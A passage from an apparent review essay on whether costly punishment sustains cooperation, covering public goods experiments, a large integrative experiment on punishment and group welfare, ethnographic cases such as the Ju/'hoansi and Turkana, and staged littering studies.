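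Students disapproved of contributing nothing even when the instructions didn't mention punishment, so punishment probably didn't create the norm, though it may have strengthened it. Among students who saw the record of an earlier group with punishment, those who saw more punishment judged a zero contribution more harshly. Groups that punish more may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the punishment changed anyone's judgement.

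The experiment supports part of the claim that punishment can stabilise "anything else". Even when giving to a common pool is wasteful, it looks generous, and a player who keeps everything while others give looks unfair. Players may have carried over a norm that usually works well, and Abbink and colleagues can't rule out that some were following a personal moral rule. A harder test of the claim would use a rule that doesn't seem generous or fair.

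Contributions were also far below the 14.1 tokens that Herrmann and colleagues observed with punishment in Melbourne, where each token returned 0.4. With the lower return, a contributor loses 0.8 on each token instead of 0.6. People may have contributed less because of this larger loss, because the norm is weaker when giving brings the group no net gain, or for both reasons.

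## Whether punishment leaves groups better off, 2008 to 2025

Punishment made groups poorer in Abbink and colleagues' game, where contributing was harmful. It can also make groups poorer when contributing is useful, because both the punisher and the target lose money. To find out whether punishment makes people better off, researchers have to measure what players earn after these losses as well as what they contribute.

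In the usual game with four players, each additional token contributed raises the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens. Each punishment point lowers the total by 4 tokens, since the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3. The group therefore breaks even only if each point leads to almost seven additional tokens in contributions. That is a lot to expect in a single round, but a free rider who starts contributing after being punished may continue for many rounds.

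### Pairs of players who could punish

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 104 students from the Boston area, who played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, both players chose one of these moves at the same time:

- cooperate, which meant paying 1 unit so that the partner received 2 (or 3, in some sessions)
- defect, which meant taking 1 unit from the partner
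- punish, which meant paying 1 unit so that the partner lost 4

After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another, so a pair played four rounds on average before the computer matched everyone with new partners. In control sessions, players could only cooperate or defect.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Partner receives 2: share of moves that were cooperative | 21.2% | 52.4% |
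| Partner receives 2: average payoff per round | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Partner receives 3: share of moves that were cooperative | 43.0% | 59.7% |
| Partner receives 3: average payoff per round | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The payoffs in this table depend on how often players chose each move. When the partner receives 2, cooperating adds 1 unit to the pair's total, defecting adds nothing, and punishing destroys 5. Players cooperated in 52.4 percent of their moves and punished in 7.6 percent, so the average payoff was 0.524 − 5 × 0.076, or 0.14. Cooperation more than doubled, but this small amount of punishment cancelled the gain. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average payoffs at either level of benefit.

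Players who punished more also earned less. In the sessions where the partner received 2, none of the five highest earners ever punished. In one game from those sessions, a player cooperated once and then punished four times, while the partner defected throughout. The punisher finished with −10 and the defector with −9. If the punisher had defected after the first round instead, and the partner had played the same way, the punisher would have finished with −2 and the partner with 3.

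Dreber and colleagues compared how players responded when a partner defected, to check whether punishers earned less only because they had happened to meet more defectors. Players who tended to punish defection earned less than those who defected in return.

But defecting in return works better in a pair than in a larger group, where it also hurts the other contributors. In the Boston experiment, players also could not cooperate or defect in any round when they punished.

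The low earnings of individual punishers are expected, given the second-order free-rider problem. The unchanged average payoff is more damaging to the case for punishment. Dreber and colleagues took it as evidence against the idea that punishment evolved because it helped groups, though they conceded that punishment might raise average payoffs in longer experiments.

### Ten rounds and fifty

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton published such an experiment later the same year. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that 207 people played a public goods game in fixed groups of three. Some groups knew they would play ten rounds, and others knew they would play 50. Each token a player contributed gave every member half a token, and a player could spend one token to take three away from another member.

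In the ten-round game, players who could punish contributed 3.6 more tokens per round than players who couldn't, but earned 4.7 fewer. In the 50-round game, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more.

These figures show roughly how much the punishment cost. If everyone in a group of three contributes one more token, each player earns half a token more. The extra contributions in the ten-round game were therefore worth 1.8 tokens per player per round, so punishment must have cost each player about 6.5 tokens per round. In the 50-round game, the extra contributions were worth 4.8 tokens and punishment cost only about 1.8.

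Players who expected 50 rounds gave more and punished less even in the first ten, so expecting a long game seems to have mattered as well as the time they had spent together. Gächter told Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, that free riders behave well because they know there are punishers in the group and fear them. The threat did not work to the very end, and average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round. Still, the magazine Reason quotes the researchers as concluding that their results support group selection models of punishment, the opposite of what Dreber and colleagues had concluded.

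Players in a laboratory may recover from punishment more easily than people outside it, because they receive new tokens every round. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters who punish a lazy companion. The fight leaves both sides weaker for the next day's hunt, so they catch less food and become weaker still. Since players usually punish most heavily in the early rounds, such losses could wipe out the benefits of a longer game.

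Retaliation can also eliminate the gains from punishment. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports an experiment in which 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. One set of groups could not punish, and another could punish anonymously once per round. In a third, players could see who had punished them and keep punishing one another over repeated stages. The table gives averages in tokens per player per round. Losses are the difference between what players actually earned and what the same contributions would have earned them without punishment.

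| | Contributions, rounds 1–15 / 16–30 | Lost to punishment, rounds 1–15 / 16–30 | Earnings, rounds 1–15 / 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.9 / 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 23.5 / 22.7 |
| Anonymous punishment | 12.3 / 14.8 | 3.8 / 1.2 | 23.6 / 27.7 |
| Retaliation possible | 12.7 / 12.5 | 4.2 / 3.2 | 23.5 / 24.3 |

With anonymous punishment, groups broke even in the first half and were clearly better off in the second, much as Gächter and his colleagues had found. Groups in which players could retaliate contributed nearly as much, but some of their members feuded, so the losses hardly shrank. These groups did not earn significantly more in the second half than groups without punishment. But with only ten groups in each condition, a real difference of 1.7 tokens could easily go undetected.

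In other experiments, groups that could punish did better with time but did not always end up better off. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, these groups earned less than the others at first, but their earnings rose steadily. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* describes a game in which one generation of players could leave resources to the next. Punishment kept cooperation going for more generations, but average earnings were no different because punishing used up the gains.

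### Counting studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, mostly leave open whether punishment makes groups better off, because they measure contributions without subtracting what players lost through punishment. Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations on average, or 0.57 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. The effect was larger in fixed groups and in games with more rounds. In the experiment by Gächter and his colleagues, it was 0.71 standard deviations with ten rounds and 1.95 with fifty. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, had also found that punishment worked better when the same people stayed together.

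Researchers have identified many other conditions that affect cooperation. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, reviewed 135 papers and listed nine factors, including incentives, communication, trust and anonymity. But a list like this doesn't show how much each factor matters, or whether one matters only when another is present. Comparing experiments is a poor way to find out, because two laboratories that use different group sizes usually differ in several other ways.

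### One game with 14 features

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tried to settle the matter by varying all the main features of the game in a single experiment. It had 7,100 participants, who made 147,618 decisions under 360 different sets of rules. The journal *Science* published the study in April 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). These are the features that the researchers varied:

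| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Players in a group | 2 to 20 |
| Rounds | 1 to 30 |
| Return to each member per coin contributed | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Size of contribution | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where a player's coins start | In the private account, or in the common pool |
| Chat window | Yes or no |
| Others' earnings and sanctions received | Visible or hidden |
| Identity of punishers and rewarders | Revealed or hidden |
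| Number of rounds | Known or unknown |
| Punishment | Available or not |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Target's loss per coin spent on punishment | 1 to 4 coins |
| Rewards | Available or not |
| Target's gain per coin spent on a reward | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

Each player received 20 coins per round. For every combination of the other 13 features, the researchers planned two versions of the game, one with punishment and one without.

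In the first wave, which was for learning, the researchers spread 320 sets of rules as evenly as possible over all these values and usually ran each set once. One group reveals little about its set of rules, because groups differ so much, but with hundreds of different games a statistical model can estimate the effects of each feature, alone and in combination. In the second wave, they drew 20 new combinations at random and ran each with and without punishment, using 8 to 12 groups for each version. They registered these combinations and the planned number of groups in advance, so they could not choose settings that suited their conclusions.

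### Measuring what a group gains

Earnings are hard to compare between games with different rules. Twenty players with a generous return will earn far more than two players with a poor one, however well each group cooperates. Alsobay and colleagues therefore used a measure that they call normalized efficiency:

normalized efficiency = (E − D) / (C − D)

E is what the group earned after all punishments and rewards. D is what it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished, and C is what it would have earned if everybody had contributed everything and nobody had punished or rewarded anyone.

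In the game with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, D is 80 and C is 128. If three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the group earns 116, so its normalized efficiency is 36/48, or 0.75. If each contributor then assigns the free rider one punishment point, the group loses 12 tokens and its efficiency drops to 0.50. With two points each, it drops to 0.25. Efficiency can be negative if people contribute nothing and still punish, and rewards can push it above 1.

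When nobody punishes or rewards, normalized efficiency is the share of their tokens that players contribute. If contributions rise by ten percentage points and efficiency rises by less, the difference was lost to sanctions.

### More cooperation and lower earnings

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, learning wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, validation wave | 74% | 82% |
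| Normalized efficiency, learning wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalized efficiency, validation wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions in both waves, but on average it left groups worse off. In the learning wave, contributions of 80 percent would have given an efficiency of about 0.80 without sanctions, but the actual efficiency was 0.63. Punishment therefore apparently destroyed about a sixth of what the groups could have gained from cooperating, though this estimate is approximate because some groups could also reward one another. The loss was statistically significant in the learning wave (P = 0.005) but fell just short of significance in the validation wave (P = 0.056).

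The effect of punishment varied widely around this average. In the learning wave, Alsobay and colleagues grouped games with similar rules into 20 clusters. Punishment lowered efficiency in 15 of them, and its effects ranged from a 44 percent loss (0.78 to 0.44) to a 43 percent gain (0.56 to 0.80). In the validation wave, the effects ranged from a 44 percent loss (0.72 to 0.40) to a 29 percent gain (0.63 to 0.81).

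The true range is probably narrower, because the highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates tend to be extreme partly by luck. The worst cluster contained only 13 games, and its estimated loss of 0.34 has a standard error of 0.22, so it could be due to chance. The gain in the best cluster is much more certain, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.07. Alsobay and colleagues report tests indicating that some of the variation in these effects is real, and they estimate that differences between settings account for about a third of it and sampling error for the rest.

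### Talking matters most

To find out which features mattered, the researchers used the learning wave to fit a model that predicts a group's earnings with punishment. The model's inputs were the rules of the game, pairs of rules in combination, and how well groups did under the same rules without punishment. They then tested it on the 20 new combinations, shuffling one feature at a time among them and measuring how much worse the predictions became. If shuffling a feature hardly changed the predictions, the model relied little on that feature.

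Shuffling the data on whether players could chat increased the model's prediction error by 60 percent. The next most important features were where the coins started (18 percent), the number of rounds (11.5 percent) and the availability of rewards (4.6 percent). Whether players had to contribute all or nothing and whether they could see one another's earnings also ranked high. Chat also came first in the four other kinds of model the researchers fitted, but the order of the remaining features varied.

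Chat always improved the predicted effect of punishment. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on how much to contribute and whom to punish, so they punish less arbitrarily and don't all punish the same free rider. Ostrom and colleagues and Andrighetto and colleagues also found in earlier experiments that sanctions worked better when players could communicate. Coordinating through chat also resembles the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in which people punish only after learning that enough others will join in.

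Talking also helps groups without punishment, so its effect on punishment is harder to isolate. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017), a simple message appealing to players' goodwill was enough to keep cooperation high over many rounds. The model by Alsobay and colleagues allows for this by including earnings without punishment. But in the learning wave, those earnings usually came from a single group, so they are a noisy measure of how well people cooperate under a given set of rules. Some of the importance of chat might therefore reflect its general benefit to cooperation.

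Chat let players cooperate in ways the researchers had not planned for. In one game, 15 players agreed to spend all their coins rewarding one another in every round. Because the rewards were worth more than they cost, the group earned 27 times as much as it would have by contributing everything to the pool. The researchers excluded this group from the analysis.

### Features that work only in combination

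Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. A group that can talk may agree on a norm early and then rarely need to enforce it, whereas a silent group may keep punishing. The benefit of a longer game was also smaller when players could see one another's earnings. They may have been discouraged by seeing free riders do well, or have feared retaliation, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

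This result is hard to reconcile with the Melbourne experiment, in which groups without chat benefited from 30 rounds of punishment. Those groups had only four members and a fairly high return, and punishers were anonymous. Alsobay and colleagues' estimate covers groups of up to 20 people and many games in which players could see who had punished them. It describes a general tendency across all these games, and small groups with anonymous punishment may be an exception.

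In half of the settings, coins started in the common pool by default, and players had to withdraw any they wanted to keep. This did not change what anyone could earn. Starting coins in the pool made punishment more beneficial when players could withdraw any amount, but less beneficial when they had to withdraw all or nothing. Visible earnings weakened the first effect and strengthened the second. Alsobay and colleagues have no ready explanation for the reversal and did not register this analysis in advance, so the result needs another test.

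Some features had more consistent effects. Punishment did better when players could also reward one another and when each contributed coin returned more to every member. However, the size of the return added little to the accuracy of the predictions.

How much a punishment took from its target, relative to what it cost the punisher, hardly mattered. This is surprising because Dreber and colleagues had made targets lose four times as much as punishers after earlier work found that this ratio promoted cooperation better than others. One possible reason is that harsher punishment deters more free riding but also destroys more money each time someone uses it, so the two effects roughly cancel out in earnings. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have fitted accidental patterns in the learning data and missed a real effect.

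### Could anyone have predicted this?

The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same 20 predictions as the model. The forecasters saw each game's rules and how efficient groups had been without punishment, then estimated the efficiency with punishment. For this task, efficiency was the ordinary measure, a group's earnings divided by what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated fully.

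They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average from the learning wave. The model scored 0.53, compared with 0.02 for the academics' average forecast and 0.05 for the public's. The model's typical error was about 4.5 percentage points of efficiency, compared with 6.5 for the academics and 6.4 for the public.

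Taking groups' results without punishment and subtracting the average loss from punishment gave worse predictions than always guessing the same number, so access to those results does not alone explain the model's success. The combination of features evidently carried useful information that people found hard to use.

None of the 553 forecasters did better than the model, but the best member of the public came extremely close. The comparison with experts also has limits. Only six of the 53 academics were invited authors of papers on public goods games. The other 47 came from a general pool of social scientists, and the researchers paid none of the 53. The model had learned from 150 matched pairs of games, which the forecasters had not seen. With only 20 settings to predict, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics runs from −0.1 to 3.7 percentage points,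 so it just includes zero.

### Beyond these players and these rules

Nearly all the participants lived in the United States, Britain or Canada and came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Herrmann and colleagues found large differences between cities under identical rules, so the model would probably do worse elsewhere, as Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge. The validation wave tested the model on new rules but with the same kind of player.

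These players also contributed an unusually high 73 percent of their coins without punishment, compared with about 37 percent in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. If a group already achieves 0.71 of the possible gain, punishment can add at most 0.29 unless players also use rewards, but it can take away much more. Contributions may have been high partly because about half the settings had a chat window and about half started with the coins in the pool.

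For the same reason, the average loss of efficiency isn't an estimate of what punishment does in the world. It depends on the researchers' decision to give each value of a feature roughly equal weight. If they had included only small groups that could talk for 30 rounds, the average might well have been a gain.

The stakes were also low, at 20 coins per round, worth less than 7 cents. The longest games lasted about 50 minutes, whereas people who share a workplace or a stairwell have years to benefit from a norm or pursue a grudge. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that these games differ greatly from real settings such as recycling, and that policymakers who want to know how an intervention would work in their own setting should run this kind of experiment there.

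## How and why people punish in small societies and daily life

In nearly all the public goods games described so far, players could pay a fixed price to take money away from one another, which people can rarely do in ordinary life. In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala asked in *Reciprocity* whether such punishment sustains cooperation anywhere outside the laboratory.

Guala accepted a narrow reading of the experiments, that they measure how people feel about free riders, but objected to a wide reading, that the games reproduce what makes cooperation work in the wider world. He found no evidence in the anthropological literature that people in small societies without a central authority use costly material punishment, except in sexual conflicts. Researchers have run punishment games in such societies, but those players also had only the options that the researchers gave them.

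Guala distinguishes two senses in which punishment can be costly. The cost is absolute when punishers lose more than they personally gain from punishing, and relative when they end up worse off than group members who left the punishing to others. In the invented platform example, a passenger who speaks up loses 0.5 and gains 0.05, and so bears both costs. If all 99 other passengers confronted the litterer together and split the loss of 0.5 equally, each would lose about 0.005 and gain 0.05, and both costs would disappear.

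### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) found that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari punish mostly through talk. She used notes on 308 conversations in Botswana and Namibia, taken first in 1974, when the Ju/'hoansi still got nearly all their food by hunting and gathering, and again in 1996 and 1997.

Criticism came up in 171 of the conversations and praise in only 22. People praised generosity just once. The Ju/'hoansi insist on being equals, and thanking someone for meat would imply that sharing creates a debt.

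About a fifth of the criticism was joking, mockery or pantomime, often as a first warning. Most of the rest was open or harsh complaint, and 2 percent of cases involved violence. The target was usually within earshot. One cattle owner listened in silence as he was accused of acting like a big shot and not sharing meat. He then said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared the meat widely.

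Low contributors receive most of the punishment in public goods games, but the Ju/'hoansi rarely scolded people who contributed little. Only five complaints were about people who did too little work, although every camp had capable members who produced far less than others. These members had lower standing and fewer chances to marry or find exchange partners.

A complaint from one person got no visible response 63 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when a group joined in. Wiessner looked more closely at 124 cases of group criticism. In 18 of them, the offender visibly reformed or promised to. In 11, the critics suffered tense relations, an end to sharing or the loss of a camp member. None of those 11 cases was about sharing or free riding.

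Guala doesn't count a broken relationship as a material cost, so he puts the material cost of punishing in these data at close to zero. That definition seems too strict for people who store little food and rely on relatives and exchange partners when it runs short. But his main point still holds, because people seem to have lost very little by criticizing free riders in particular.

Wiessner argues that punishment did little harm because the Ju/'hoansi had learned to limit the harm. Men often left criticism to women when a quarrel between men might turn violent. Some people usually held back so that the target still had enough support to stay in the camp. Everyone present took part in only 43 of 128 cases. These methods did not stop homicide from rising sharply as alcohol spread between 1993 and 2003, and offenders faced few consequences.

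Her findings also count against metanorms as an explanation. She never saw anyone punish a person for failing to punish, either in these conversations or in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi.

### Taking meat, moving away and killing

Guala's best-known example comes from the Mbuti of central Congo, who hunted by driving animals into a long line of nets. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described how a man named Cephu secretly set up his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, and one headman calmly suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important to stay on equal terms. The few families in Cephu's group could not hunt effectively alone, so he apologised. The others took all his meat, even from his wife's cooking pot, but one of them later brought Cephu's family some food.

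This was material punishment of a free rider, but unlike punishment in most public goods games, it destroyed nothing, because the punishers ate the meat. Cephu was too outnumbered to retaliate. Some groups avoid even this much confrontation. When asked what they do about a lazy or stingy companion, the Hadza of East Africa most often say that they move away.

In a reply published with Guala's article, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm reports that ethnographers recorded executions in 24 of 50 foraging societies. The offence was malicious sorcery in 11 of the societies and repeated murder in five, but cheating over meat in only one. The true numbers may be higher, because colonial governments treated executions as murder, which gave people reason to hide them.

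In six of ten societies that Boehm studied separately, the group had a close male relative kill the offender, usually by ambush. This greatly reduced the risk of revenge, because the people most likely to seek it were the executioner's own family. The executioner still lost a relative, while the rest of the group benefited without doing anything. Boehm doesn't think the others were free riders by nature, since kinship decided who had to act.

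### Deserters among the Turkana

The Turkana of Kenya provide the strongest evidence against Guala's claim. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) examines 88 recent raids by these nomadic herders, who have no central government. A typical raid involved several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions. A man who hangs back is safer, and his absence barely affects the outcome, so a raid is a public goods problem in which contributors risk their lives.

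Cowardice and desertion occurred among the Turkana, and the community punished both. According to Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson, who also replied to Guala, community members first decide whether a man has committed an offence. Men of his own age group then beat him, even though they are not the people he endangered. Offenders may also have to pay a fine, according to an Arizona State University page on the Turkana. Punishing takes time and can damage valuable relationships.

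This is material punishment of free riders by third parties, and it has nothing to do with sexual conflict. But the study doesn't show what would happen without punishment, and Mathew and Boyd say only that punishment sustains cooperation "at least in part". The evidence also depends on what men told the researchers. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew spent nine and a half months in the field and worked with men recruited in a border town, because the settlements around it were at high risk of raids.

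The Turkana decide on punishment together, unlike players who each privately choose how much to take from a free rider. Bowles and colleagues describe an even more organised system among the Walbiri of Australia, whose communities chose a punisher and appointed people to protect him from retaliation. Punishers sometimes needed this protection. Among the neighbouring Aranda, elders sent young men to execute wrongdoers, and in two recorded cases the wrongdoer's relatives killed the executioners.

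### Guards and graduated fines

People who share a pasture, forest or fishery for generations often set up more formal arrangements. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared case studies of these arrangements from six continents. Guala lists features that Ostrom found in the ones that lasted, including stable membership, rewards for monitoring, ways to settle disputes, and graduated fines.

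Graduated sanctions start small and become heavier for repeated or more serious offences. This gives them an advantage over the fixed penalties in most experiments. Someone who breaks a rule by mistake or in an emergency loses little but still learns that others are watching. Because the penalties increase, a persistent offender can't treat the fine as a small fee for breaking the rule.

The economist Marco Casari studied a similar system in more than two hundred villages in Trentino, in northern Italy. Between about 1200 and 1800, many of them adopted written charters for their common pastures. The charters made it hard to sell grazing rights or admit newcomers, so the same families could expect to share the land for generations. Guards fined rule-breakers and kept a third of each fine. Villagers who reported a violation received a similar reward, and a local court settled disputes.

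Because the guards were paid, they had much less reason to leave punishment to others. They mostly fined trespassers and seldom villagers. The villagers may have obeyed the rules, or their neighbours may have dealt with them through gossip and reproach. Small and remote villages were less likely to have a charter, which suggests that people who knew one another well had less need of one.

Guala sees these cases as support for what he calls weak reciprocity, in which people cooperate and punish because it benefits them in the long run. But someone still has to set up the system by writing a charter and persuading the neighbours to accept it. This work benefits the whole village, so the second-order free-rider problem arises again at that stage, though only once and not every time someone breaks a rule.

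### How much do the two sides disagree?

Guala's critics say he defines costly punishment too narrowly. Bowles and colleagues count punishment as costly whenever the punisher loses more than they gain, however small the loss. They add that models of strong reciprocity usually work only if the cost is low. Guala answers that a theory of low-cost punishment would lead to almost the same practical advice as his own: keeping costs low, making relationships last and letting information circulate. He may be right about the advice, but that doesn't explain why people punish at even a small cost to themselves.

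Bowles and colleagues also argue that behaviour in experiments predicts behaviour outside them. Brazilian shrimpers who contributed more in a public goods game cut larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape. In Ethiopia, herder groups with more conditional cooperators planted more trees. These results are good evidence that people bring their willingness to cooperate into the laboratory, but they don't show whether people also bring their willingness to punish.

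Casari describes a night when someone cut down 1,800 young grapevines in the region he studied. The same community had seen seven similar attacks in five years. He counts these attacks as costly punishment, but most of the culprits are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether they were enforcing a norm or pursuing a grudge.

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis argue that the absence of costly punishment in ethnographies of small societies doesn't show what people would do if it were their only option, because people there meet again and have many other ways to respond to an offence. The two researchers therefore tested strangers in a subway station.

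### A diary of everyday violations

Molho and colleagues asked 257 Dutch adults to report every evening for two weeks on any behaviour they had found immoral, unacceptable or improper. The participants described about 1,500 violations (the paper gives both 1,507 and 1,468). Of the 1,236 daily reports that included a violation, 44.1 percent described gossiping about the offender, 35.4 percent confronting them and 34.8 percent avoiding them. Some reports described more than one of these responses.

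People gossiped more than they confronted offenders partly because they had more opportunities to gossip. When participants had been present at the violation, they confronted the offender 42.6 percent of the time and gossiped 45.9 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Confrontation was much rarer when one stranger had wronged another, as when someone litters in front of strangers.

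The table, calculated from the paper's coefficients, shows how three features of a violation changed the odds of each response. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each row gives the effect of a one-step increase on the researchers' scale.

| | Confronting | Gossiping | Avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More morally wrong | −14% | +26% | +28% |
| Participant has more power relative to the offender | +62% | −16% | −15% |
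| Participant values the offender more | +17% | −9% | −13% |

The researchers measured how much participants valued an offender by asking how much money they would give up so that the offender could receive €10. Being the victim made the biggest difference, nearly tripling the odds that a participant confronted the offender.

Molho and colleagues conclude that people weigh the benefit of changing someone's behaviour against the risk of retaliation. It is more useful to correct a friend than a stranger, and safer to confront a subordinate than a boss. Someone who has done something very wrong may also seem more likely to retaliate. Guala mentions a similar pattern in Detroit's Chaldean community, whose members reproach one another directly over minor matters such as recycling but respond to serious offences with gossip.

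These are correlations and may have other explanations. For example, people may hear about serious offences more often than they witness them. The study also counted telling anyone about the violation as gossip, whether or not it harmed the offender, so much of this punishment may have been as mild as the teasing among the Ju/'hoansi.

### What moves people to punish

Participants in the diary study who felt angrier were more likely to use each form of punishment, which is consistent with Fehr and Gächter's questionnaire results on anger at free riders. Disgust was linked more to gossip and avoidance than to confrontation. But anger doesn't fully explain what people did. They felt a similar urge to punish whether the offender had wronged them or someone else, but they were far more likely to act on it when they were the victims.

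That difference suggests self-interest, since victims gain the most from deterring a repeat offence. But if people consciously aimed to deter, they should punish more harshly when an offence is hard to detect. In a reply to Guala, Nicolas Baumard cites several experiments in which people responded to how much harm the offender had done and whether it was intentional, and mostly ignored the chance of detection and how widely others would hear of the punishment. Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment with hidden punishments also suggests that people don't consciously aim to deter.

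In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) varied how easily each player could punish. Without discussing it, groups tended to leave punishment to the member who could punish most easily, even when that person lost money by doing so. Players evidently took the cost of punishing into account, but money alone can't explain why that member punished at a loss.

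The psychologist Pat Barclay, who also replied to Guala, separates the feelings that make someone punish from the reasons humans evolved those feelings. An angry person may not think about the future at all, even if anger evolved because it made others treat our ancestors better. So experiments showing that people don't calculate the benefits of deterrence don't rule out that punishment evolved because of those benefits.

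People also seem to want to express disapproval. Some will pay to send a symbolic punishment that takes no money from its target. Feinberg, Cheng and Willer describe experiments in which people who had watched someone act selfishly felt frustrated, and felt better after warning that person's next partner. Some gave up part of their earnings to send the warning. They may have wanted to protect the partner as well as to voice their annoyance, so these experiments don't isolate disapproval as a motive.

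In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that punishing a selfish person can signal that the punisher is trustworthy. This would give even an uninvolved bystander a selfish reason to punish, although the bystander need not be aware of it. The field evidence is not encouraging for such theories. Among the Ju/'hoansi, Wiessner tested the related idea that people punish to show that they would make good mates or allies. Young unmarried adults, who had the most to gain from such a display, criticised others least. The Ju/'hoansi called frequent or harsh critics by a name that translates as "angry, sharp, or biting thing". The most respected landowners stayed out of the criticism in 28 of the 45 group cases where they were present.

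Mathew also notes that people like punishers less than second-order free riders and see them as aggressive. People can trust someone they don't like, so this doesn't refute the proposal by Jordan and colleagues. But punishers can gain trust only if observers believe they act out of a dislike of selfishness and not out of spite or greed.

### When punishers are paid

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, used a game that gave people an obvious reason to doubt a punisher's motives. One player received $20 and could either keep it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had done. Some third players received a bonus for taking money, and the first player knew about the bonus but not its size.

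In a single-round experiment with 950 people, about 58 percent shared when there was no punisher, 59 percent when there was an unpaid punisher and 49 percent when there was a paid one. The paid punisher made people less generous before anyone had been punished. The unpaid punisher made no difference, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary third-party punishment works well.

A second experiment lasted 12 rounds and recorded what the punishers did. Unpaid punishers took money from 51 percent of players who kept everything and 8 percent of those who shared. For paid punishers, the rates were 72 and 23 percent. At these rates, if the deduction is $10, a player with an unpaid punisher can expect to end up with $14.90 after keeping everything and $9.20 after sharing, a difference of $5.70. With a paid punisher, the figures are $12.80 and $7.70, a difference of $5.10. Players therefore gave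 up slightly less by sharing when punishers were paid, but they still shared less.

They may have expected worse treatment than they got. To test this, Alam and Rai programmed the punisher in a third experiment to punish every player who kept the money and no one who shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap between people with supposedly paid and unpaid punishers did not close. In a fourth experiment, the rules allowed punishers to take money only from players who had kept everything, and the gap disappeared.

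Alam and Rai conclude that people read punishment as a message about the punisher's intentions and the norm. If the punisher earns money from punishing, the target can't tell whether the punisher objects to selfishness or just wants the bonus, and has less reason to think that sharing will prevent punishment. Payment also seems to change what people think the game is for. When asked to imagine the game with a paid punisher, 72 percent said its purpose was to maximise earnings, compared with 53 percent of those who imagined an unpaid one. The experiments don't show how much of the drop in sharing came from this belief and how much from fear of unfair punishment.

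Many people who stood to benefit from sharing did not foresee the problem. When 399 people in the second player's role could choose a type of punisher or none, 42.5 percent chose a paid one. Most of those also chose the harsher penalty, which left them with expected earnings of $4.73, compared with $5.84 without a punisher.

These results can be reconciled with the Trentino charters, which paid guards for every fine and lasted for centuries. The guards were supposed to fine only people who had broken a written rule, and villagers could take a disputed case to a local court. This was closer to the fourth experiment, in which payment did no harm because punishers could not punish anyone who had shared. The villagers also knew the guards and how much they earned from a fine, while Alam and Rai's participants were Americans recruited online who knew only that the punisher was being paid.

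## Staged littering in European and American cities, 2011 to 2018

Researchers who study how strangers enforce a norm often stage the violation themselves, because real violations can be rare in a clean station. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis spent four days in the main subway station of Athens and saw no littering except what their assistants staged. Other teams later staged littering in Germany, Switzerland and New York.

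In the usual version of the experiment, an actor waits until one person is close enough to see, then drops a cup or a bottle, obviously on purpose. A colleague stands a few metres away, perhaps behind a newspaper, checks that the person has noticed, and records their reaction. After the person leaves, the team picks up the litter and repeats the procedure with someone else.

Staging the littering gives researchers some of the control they have in a laboratory, because they decide who litters, what the person drops and who sees it. The witness doesn't know they are in a study, so they have no reason to impress the researchers. In a big station the witness and the litterer will probably never meet again, so the witness gains little by improving the litterer's habits. A lone witness can't leave the reprimand to somebody else, which removes the second-order free-rider problem.

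A lone witness is unusual on a busy platform, and the method has other limitations. Most teams count only spoken reprimands as punishment, because a glance or a shake of the head is hard to interpret. They also miss anything the witness later tells friends. They rely on surveys of other people in the same place to learn why witnesses stay silent. And because the litterer is an actor, the trials show how often people punish littering but not whether punishment reduces it.

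### Litter and blocked escalators in Athens

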